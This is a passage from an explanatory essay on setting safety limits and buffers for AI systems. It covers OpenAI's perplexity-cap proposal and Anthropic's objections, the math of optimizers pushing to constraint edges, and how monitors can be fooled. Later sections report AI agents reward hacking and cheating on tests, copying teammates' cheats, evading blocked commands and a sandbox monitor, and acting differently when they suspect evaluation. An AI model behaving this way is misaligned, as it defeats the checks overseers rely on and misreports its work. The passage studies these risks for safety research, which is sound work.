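A warning line that most models have crossed no longer helps developers tell which ones need special care. Developers may come to treat the yellow zone as normal, as controllers near Washington did with conflict alerts that were mostly nuisances. The line could still be in the right place, since models may have become persuasive enough to need stronger safeguards. The framework's success would then depend on whether developers apply those safeguards to nearly everything they release.

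### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea of a common numerical scale. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In that stage, called pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

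$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In 2023, Anthropic suggested using this measure to estimate effective compute.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

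OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

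How much warning such a scale gives depends on how fast models move along it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A model would take about 11 months to cross a buffer 0.02 wide at the old rate, and less than seven weeks at the new one.

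Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The table combines figures from Kaplan's reply as reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

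| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The 2023 version of effective compute had the same flaw when evaluators measured it by pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 would have looked about the same size, and only the tests run every three months would have detected the difference.

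Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because a cap would give companies a reason to put more effort into the second stage of training. That stage is already important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

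Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the measure by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable as before. Lowering the probability of every correct token by only 2 per cent would raise log-perplexity by $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02, which is the whole width of Pachocki's window. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for reasons that might be genuine.

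Even honest companies would need to measure perplexity in a common unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total of 900 units of surprise. The model that uses 1,300 tokens scores 0.69 per token, and the one that uses 1,600 scores 0.56. A simple comparison of these scores would make Anthropic appear closer to the limit. This gives Anthropic an interest in the outcome, but it does not make Kaplan wrong. Dividing by words or characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test data.

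The last objection is that a limit could encourage companies to take other risks. Kaplan fears that companies kept from improving pretraining would turn to reinforcement learning, where models may be more likely to depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to recent incidents. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a company could raise its effective compute ninefold as soon as a two-year cap ended, which would exceed the entire buffer of 2023.

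Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that serious cheating would probably come to light and that companies could add further limits once a first standard existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start and named the neglect of later training as a difficulty, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests.

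Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: the abilities of the fully trained model, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures could be combined as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which used loss to help decide when to test a model and tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether to stop. A developer who games the loss measure under such a policy delays a test, and a second testing schedule based on the calendar can limit the delay. If loss is itself the limit, gaming it lets a more capable model through.

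## Why an optimizer settles at the edge of its constraint

A company that agreed to a cap on perplexity would have good reason to train right up to it, since stopping earlier would give up capability without any benefit in return. Fishing boats gather along a reserve's border for a similar reason. People usually drift to the edge of a constraint, as Rasmussen described, but an optimizer gets there by calculation, so some of the usual ways of sizing a buffer no longer work.

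### The price of margin

Suppose a chemical plant that runs its reactor at a pressure of $x$ bar earns $P(x) = 20x - x^2$ dollars an hour. Profit peaks at 10 bar, at 100 dollars an hour. The vessel may burst above 8 bar, so the owner sets the outer edge of the allowed range at 6 bar. Below 6 bar, any small increase in pressure raises the profit, so a program that maximizes profit will choose exactly 6 bar and earn 84 dollars an hour. If the edge were at 12 bar, the program would choose 10 bar and the constraint would not reduce profit.

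When profit has a single peak, either the constraint does not reduce the maximum profit or the best permitted option lies exactly at the limit. If profit has several peaks, the best permitted option may instead be a lower peak inside the limit.

A constraint is *active* when the best option lies on it. According to *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), keeping a plant at its active constraints is usually the most important part of running it profitably. The solver in *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) moves any control setting outside its permitted range to the nearest bound and keeps it there unless moving away would improve the result.

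The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ measures what an active constraint costs. For the reactor,

$$L(x,\lambda) = P(x) - \lambda(x-6).$$

At the best permitted pressure the slope of $L$ is zero, so $\lambda = P'(6) = 20 - 12 = 8$. Near 6 bar, extra margin costs about 8 dollars an hour per bar, or about 80 cents an hour for a tenth of a bar. Each additional bar of buffer costs more than the last. Moving the edge from 8 bar to 7 costs 5 dollars an hour, and moving it from 7 to 6 costs another 7. The multiplier also measures how much the operator would gain from a gauge that reads slightly low, so a costlier buffer gives people and programs more reason to get around it.

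### Controllers that back off

An industrial controller that optimizes is the closest engineering precedent for a constrained AI system. In model predictive control, a computer uses a model of the plant to search for the most profitable series of adjustments that stays within the constraints. It makes the first adjustment, measures the result and searches again. The most profitable plan often keeps the plant right at the limit set by a constraint, so a small error can push the plant past it.

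*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from the manufacture of antibody drugs. The factory must reject its product if the share of molecules with a certain sugar structure falls below 35 per cent, which is also the most profitable share. If the factory aims for 35 per cent and the share fluctuates evenly around that target, the product fails half the time. The factory therefore has to aim above 35 per cent, by a margin that minimizes the combined cost of rejected product and operating away from the optimum.

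Suppose the share varies normally with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each point of margin costs 1 dollar an hour, and an hour of rejected product costs 20 dollars. With a margin of $m$ points, the expected hourly cost is $m + 20\,\Phi(-m)$, which is lowest when $m$ is about 2.0. If an hour of rejected product cost 200 dollars, the best margin would be only about 3.0 points. This calculation needs a price for crossing the limit, and nobody has agreed on one for an assistant that takes over a user's decision.

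Process engineers call such a margin a *back-off*. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) writes the tightened constraint as

$$g(x) + b \le 0,$$

where $g(x)$ is zero at the limit and negative on the safe side, and $b$ is the back-off. For the reactor, $g(x) = x - 8$ and $b = 2$. A large back-off sacrifices performance, while a small one may fail to keep the plant within its limit. Meeting the constraint on average is not enough, because, as *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) points out, the plant may still break it very often.

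Engineers can size a back-off by simulation. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) simulates the controller many times with random errors and takes initial back-offs from the spread of the results. It then scales them up or down until a required share of runs stays within the constraints. The controller pushes against the tightened constraint in every run, so the final back-offs reflect both the optimizer's behavior and the plant's variation.

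Robust predictive control instead computes the buffer from the worst possible error. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200 degrees, disturbances can shift its temperature by up to 2 degrees each minute, and the controller removes half of any existing error each minute. In the worst case, every disturbance pushes the temperature up by the full 2 degrees. The error then approaches $2 + 1 + 0.5 + \dots = 4$ degrees, so the controller has to plan for at most 196. In general,

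$$b = \frac{w}{1-a},$$

where $w$ is the largest disturbance and $a$ is the share of the error that remains after each minute. If the controller removed only a tenth of the error each minute, $a$ would be 0.9 and the buffer would have to be 20 degrees. This *constraint tightening* needs no probabilities, but its guarantee fails if a disturbance ever exceeds $w$.

Engineers don't tighten every constraint. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) does not tighten the limits on control inputs because they typically represent real limits of the equipment. A valve cannot physically open past its maximum, so that limit needs no margin. Too large a back-off can also put the desired operating point outside the permitted region, so the plant never reaches it.

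All these methods assume that errors come from outside the controller, for example from impure raw materials. But an optimizer that compares many options tends to select the ones whose errors make them look better than they are.

### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen option looks better than it is by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, and with ten options by 1.54.

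Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v$ stand for true values and $\hat v$ for estimates. Option $i$ has the highest estimate and option $j$ is truly the best. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The first step holds because $v_j$ is the highest true value, and the second because $\hat v_i$ is the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

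The same selection effect weakens a safety buffer. Suppose a monitor estimates how far each option is from the limit, with a standard error of $\sigma$, and rejects any that appears closer than $1.645\sigma$. An option exactly on the limit passes 5 per cent of the time. Suppose an optimizer then finds $N$ such options, each more rewarding than anything safely inside the limit, and the monitor's errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^N$.

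| Tempting options on the limit | Chance that at least one passes a buffer of $1.645\sigma$ | Buffer needed to keep that chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1.645\sigma$ |
| 10 | 40% | $2.57\sigma$ |
| 100 | 99.4% | $3.28\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | $5.32\sigma$ |

A buffer that works for a single option therefore gives almost no protection when an optimizer chooses among a hundred. If the errors are normally distributed, however, the necessary buffer grows slowly with the number of options. Going from a hundred options to a million widens it by only 62 per cent, because the probability of an error falls so quickly with its size.

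Shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. The chosen option's estimate has a 75 per cent chance of being too high if the errors are independent, but only 50 per cent if they are identical. For the monitor, identical errors would bring the chance of a failure back to 5 per cent however many options there were. But in a failure, every option on the limit would pass.

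Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically by combining them with prior expectations. Suppose the monitor puts an option $2\sigma$ inside the limit, while past experience suggests that such tempting options lie on the limit on average, with a spread of $\sigma$. The two sources then deserve equal weight, so the combined estimate is only $1\sigma$ inside the limit. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior probabilities should come from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to online experiments, where the changes a company decides to launch tend to look better than they are. A company that runs many experiments can learn from their results how far to discount the next one, but an AI developer with few confirmed violations has much less evidence for choosing a discount.

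### Heavy tails and deliberate search

The buffer grows slowly with the number of options if errors are normally distributed. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, and that 5 per cent of errors still exceed $1.645\sigma$. For 100 options, the buffer would have to be $7.6\sigma$ instead of $3.28\sigma$. For a million, it would have to be about $163\sigma$, which would probably rule out most useful options.

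*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a related problem in a common method of training chatbots. Developers train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. To keep the chatbot from exploiting $X$, developers penalize its *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from the original model's.

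Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the error has heavy tails, because the score can then rise through error alone, however tightly developers limit the KL divergence. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers is overrated by at least 1,000 points. Training could raise that frequency to 1 in 100, which would raise the average score by about 10 points with a KL divergence of less than 0.1. If errors of a million points occur once in a trillion answers, raising their frequency to 1 in 100,000 raises the average by the same 10 points with a KL divergence below 0.0002. The other 99,999 answers stay as they were, so true quality hardly changes.

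The name "catastrophic Goodhart" comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score. If they are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to see which kind of error they have, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an unusually high score. A chatbot that used the best result 1 per cent of the time would gain only 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. One reward model was small and the other medium-sized, so the finding may not apply to larger ones. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and quality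 are independent in practice.

Even light tails give little protection when a search targets the error itself. Suppose a monitor's estimate depends on 100 features of a plan, such as particular phrases, and each feature wrongly shifts the estimate up or down by $0.1\sigma$. In a random plan the shifts mostly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If an optimizer sets every feature to the favourable value, the error is $10\sigma$. Random sampling would need about $10^{30}$ tries to find that plan, but an optimizer with access to the estimate could find it in 100 steps by changing one feature at a time. The $5.32\sigma$ buffer that was wide enough for a million independent options would fail. Hiding the estimate slows this search, although the optimizer may still learn from which plans pass.

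### Structures with nothing to spare

In the 1970s the British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned that optimizing a structure can make it fragile. A column built from many thin bars can fail because the whole column bends or because a single bar buckles. If the column would bend at a load of 100 and the bars would buckle at 150, an optimizer can take material from the bars and use it to stiffen the column. This increases the load the column can carry until both failures occur at the same load, perhaps 120.

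In theory the new column is stronger. But a real column is never perfectly straight, and a slight bend puts extra load on some of the bars. As they begin to buckle, the column loses stiffness and bends further, so it may collapse well below 120. In a common form of buckling theory, the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection. If both are fractions and the constant is 1, an imperfection of 0.001 reduces strength by 1 per cent and one of 0.027 reduces it by 9 per cent. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at about 40 per cent of the theoretical load for a perfect dome.

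In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. The panels had been designed with an optimization program that used a linear theory of buckling. The final failure of every panel showed different kinds of buckling interacting. An AI system that stays just within several separate constraints might likewise cause harm through a combination that none of them covers.

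Most buildings are far less optimized than this. *Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (Moynihan and Allwood, 2014) examined 10,130 beams in 23 British building designs. It calculated each beam's *utilization ratio*, the greatest demand on the beam divided by the most that the design code allows. The average was 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by the mass of the beams. Because steel beams come in standard sizes, a realistic average would be about 0.90 rather than 1, so designers could have removed roughly 36 per cent of the beam steel and still met the code. The calculation left out floor vibration, so some beams were less underused than they appeared.

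Moynihan and Allwood thought steel went unused mainly because designers repeat a few beam sizes to save labour. *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames*, a later study, also found 36 per cent of the mass unused, but neither the frame's regularity nor its cost explained the variation. Designers seemed reluctant to let utilization exceed 0.8, and this accounted for most of the excess. If that is right, much of the unused steel is an informal buffer on top of the official one. Designs made with software had less of this extra steel.

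Moynihan and Allwood call the extra steel surplus that does not enhance safety. It is more than the code requires, but it can absorb a mistake. Suppose the code's load factor is 1.5, and an error halves a beam's strength. A beam with a utilization of 0.40 would still carry its full design load. A beam with a utilization of 0.90 would fail even under the expected load, since $0.90/(1.5 \times 0.5) = 1.2$. However, much of the extra steel is in the wrong place, because the beams with the highest utilization, and so the least steel to spare, tend to be the large ones in the middle of the building.

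Removing slack also weakens the evidence for the safety factors. Code committees chose their targets partly because existing buildings had performed well, and many of those buildings were probably stronger than the code required. That record is a poor guide to buildings designed by a program that makes every beam only as strong as the code requires. Similarly, a rule that worked for human employees, who seldom went as far as it allowed, may fail for an optimizer that goes right up to the limit.

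### Finding a way around

A wide buffer does not help if an optimizer can go around it. *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when designers forbid a harmful strategy, the AI's best remaining strategy is often a very similar one just outside the ban. If designers tell an AI to make people happy but forbid it from giving them heroin, it may find another drug with almost the same effect. If they forbid an assistant from sending a resignation letter without asking, it might schedule the letter for tomorrow or forward the draft to the user's manager for comments.

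The argument applies when the AI searches for actions that achieve a goal, has too many possible actions for anyone to list, and lacks a complete definition of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because there are only eight other squares and none is equivalent to the centre. Tax law is more like the AI case, since people who lose one loophole often find a similar one.

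A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example from AI. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame, and when the organizers changed the rules to block its strategy, it found a similar one. The post itself suggests giving an AI many examples of bans so that it learns the general principle and can infer unwritten bans. The post doesn't settle whether an AI could learn this without also learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

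*Nearest unblocked strategy* instead recommends listing the permitted strategies and forbidding everything else. This blocks unforeseen workarounds, but also good ideas that nobody thought to list. It works best for actions that designers can specify exactly, such as opening particular files, and less well for conversation.

### Limiting the search

Designers can also limit how hard a system searches. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1 per cent.

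A quantilizer cannot choose any action more than $1/q$ times as often as it occurs in the original distribution. Suppose people would take a disastrous shortcut once in a million times. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would take it at most once in 10,000 times, even if it had the highest score and a maximizer would therefore take it every time. The same reasoning limits the expected hidden harm to $1/q$ times that of ordinary behaviour, and nobody has to measure how far each action is from a limit.

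A quantilizer scores lower than an optimizer that picks the best action it can find. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution, the top 1 per cent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages about 4.9. The guarantee also limits harm only relative to ordinary behaviour, so if people regularly do something harmful, a quantilizer may do it up to $1/q$ times as often.

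Repeated decisions can weaken the guarantee much further. If harm comes only from a particular combination of ten actions, ten separate choices with $q = 0.1$ could make that combination up to $10^{10}$ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but relies on assuming that the hidden penalties add up. That assumption fails for an assistant whose suggestions are each harmless but together steer a user's life.

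In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) showed that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score. If the unmeasured part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating people has a guaranteed minimum. Carey then compared quantilizers with imitation and with full optimization in three simple simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a pinball game, an optimizer could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

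The quantilizers did better than the optimizers on the true objective in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, also did much better than imitation in a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a driving task. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so these experiments support the method but don't confirm Carey's account of when it should work best.

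A designer can combine a quantilizer with a buffer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary proposals lies on the limit, the monitor's errors are normal, and nearly all other proposals pass. A buffer of $1.645\sigma$ lets through 5 per cent of the proposals on the limit, or 1 in 20,000 of all proposals. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would then choose a proposal on the limit at most about once in 200 decisions. With a buffer of $3.28\sigma$, it would do so at most about once in 19,000. A full optimizer has no such bound, because it will choose a proposal on the limit whenever one passes and scores highest.

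## What tests show about AI systems near a limit

In theory, an optimizer settles at the edge of its constraint. Researchers can check this by training agents under a limit and recording where they end up. The usual method is *constrained reinforcement learning*. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while its *cost*, a separate tally of harmful events, stays below a limit on average.

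### Agents trained under a cost limit

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals while keeping clear of hazards, helped make this a standard experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits Safety Gym and a successor with popularizing a method that charges the agent a price for each unit of cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, as in the example of the chemical reactor, but here the training program has to discover it. After each round of training, the program sets

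$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \alpha\,(C_t - d)\big),$$

where $C_t$ is the average cost in that round, $d$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a small step size. With a limit of 10, an average cost of 15 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the price rises by 0.05 a round. A price above zero stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit, so if the limit binds at all, this method steers the agent to the edge.

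The penalty also lags. An agent can cross the limit before the penalty is high enough to stop it, and the penalty stays high for a while after the agent is back within the limit. According to the textbook, training can therefore oscillate. Newer versions of the method also adjust the penalty based on the current size of the excess and how fast it is changing.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) recorded such a sequence in simulated robots that had to stay below a speed limit. On two four-legged robots, the average cost was zero after 100,000 interactions with the simulator, then grew as the agents used the remaining allowance to earn more reward. One robot exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions, then returned below it. The early zero is poor evidence of caution, because a robot that has not learned to run cannot break a speed limit.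 A weak language model's clean record may likewise reflect a lack of ability rather than caution.

### Whether a tighter training limit helps

Like an industrial controller, an agent that meets a limit on average can still break it often, so a designer may train it to a tighter limit than the real one. An experiment in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) suggests that agents do follow a tightened limit, though training is less stable. It trained a customer-service agent that could hand out vouchers, with a target rate of either 30 or 20 per cent. Training settled smoothly at the 30 per cent target, but at 20 per cent the agent began to raise its voucher rate again around step 60, and the rate came back down only after the penalty rose sharply. A company whose real limit was 30 per cent could create a buffer by training to 20, but two training curves from one task are weak evidence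 that this works in general.

A limit of zero can be impossible to meet. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to keep a building within a comfortable temperature range while saving energy. The building sometimes started outside the range, so no agent could achieve zero violations, and the penalty for violations rose to its maximum in all ten training runs. These agents violated the range less than agents with a much lower fixed penalty, but they used more energy.

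Overriding the agent worked better than penalizing it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studied controllers that save communication by waiting as long as possible between signals to a machine. One type was penalized for predicted violations. Its best versions still broke the hard limit at rates of 8 per cent for a pendulum and 35 per cent for a quadcopter. By the end of training, the rates had risen to 43 and 59 per cent. The final pendulum rate had a standard deviation of 49 points between runs, so some runs must have failed very often and others hardly at all.

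The second type of controller replaced the agent's choice whenever a check predicted a violation. By design, it had no hard violations, and it could wait 0.385 seconds between signals to the pendulum, compared with 0.304 for the penalized agent. This only works if the check can predict violations. A program can predict a pendulum's angle, but nobody has a comparable check for whether an assistant is about to take over a user's decision. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) similarly benefited from a simple setting, where it could guarantee a minimum of real performance by capping a measured cost because an exact equation linked the two.

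### Language models that exploit the test

Language-model agents often have rules that limit how they may complete a task. Breaking such a rule to get a passing score is one form of *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how work is graded. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers.

It can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering coding tasks so that models can pass only by cheating. Leading models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

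Telling a model not to cheat had little effect in 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR test in which a model reward-hacked in 80 per cent of attempts.

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

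If METR tried each instruction about 20 times, as the round figures suggest, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two attempts. The table therefore cannot be used to rank the instructions, but it shows that none came close to stopping the behaviour.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that *ImpossibleBench* found an exception for Anthropic's Claude models, and that another benchmark, SpecBench, found less cheating among more capable models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend in cybersecurity tests, although every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. AISI used another language model to find the attempts and treats its rates as lower bounds. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

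Task difficulty seems to affect whether models respect limits. Rogero reports that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying to get around the problem, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. When developers of the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain commands, their agents looked for others that would do the same job, much as *Nearest unblocked strategy* would predict.

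Cheating also makes it harder to measure how close a model is to a capability threshold. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. A threshold stated in hours would need at least a 24-fold buffer to cover that range.

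### Cheating that spreads

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such teams, with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench* and were explicitly told not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, they could read a file of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

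The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
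| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

Catching a cheat was therefore not enough if other agents could still read it. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, and that the cheat itself shows them a method that passes. The first explanation has strong support, because changing only the label changed how many agents copied the same code. Even a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests seems to have encouraged cheating. Of the 68 agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of the 68 who did not read it.

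Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Within four rounds, 30 per cent of the agents were cheating. The rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents cheated within four rounds.

These results undermine a common reason for using several agents, which is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose three agents check a piece of work in turn and each has a 7 per cent chance of cheating. If they act independently, the probability that all three cheat is $0.07^3$, or about 1 in 2,900. If the second and third copy an accepted cheat 94 per cent of the time, the probability is at least $0.07 \times 0.94 \times 0.94$, or about 1 in 16. The calculation of how the optimizer's curse erodes a buffer also assumed independent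 errors. Shared errors occur together, and when errors spread from one agent to another, their number also increases.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats more often may depend on the setting. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How often a first cheat appears and spreads in ordinary commercial use is still unknown.

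### Falling violation rates

Some newer models break rules much less often than older ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5.

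Instructions may also have become more effective. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety assessment, gives results for models that operated a computer's graphical interface after being told not to hack the task. Claude Opus 4.6 still hacked the task in 31.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

Progress has not been steady on every measure. When AISI started models partway through an attempt to sabotage research, Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage 3 per cent of the time, the later Mythos Preview 7 per cent and Opus 4.7 never. A result of zero is also weak evidence unless the sample is large. For example, Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of Vaid's 84 cases, but this only rules out cheating rates above about 3.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

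A model can also become less likely to try to leave a sandbox while becoming better at it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) describes another AISI test, in which researchers asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 per cent of runs. It escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, or about 16 per cent of all runs. Models AISI had tested earlier succeeded in less than 15 per cent of their attempts. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

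### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a beam or an altimeter, a language model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and many models now do suspect this. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarizes a 2025 experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI reasoning models and counted *covert actions*, such as hidden rule-breaking. Removing the suspicion of a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. However, a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual.

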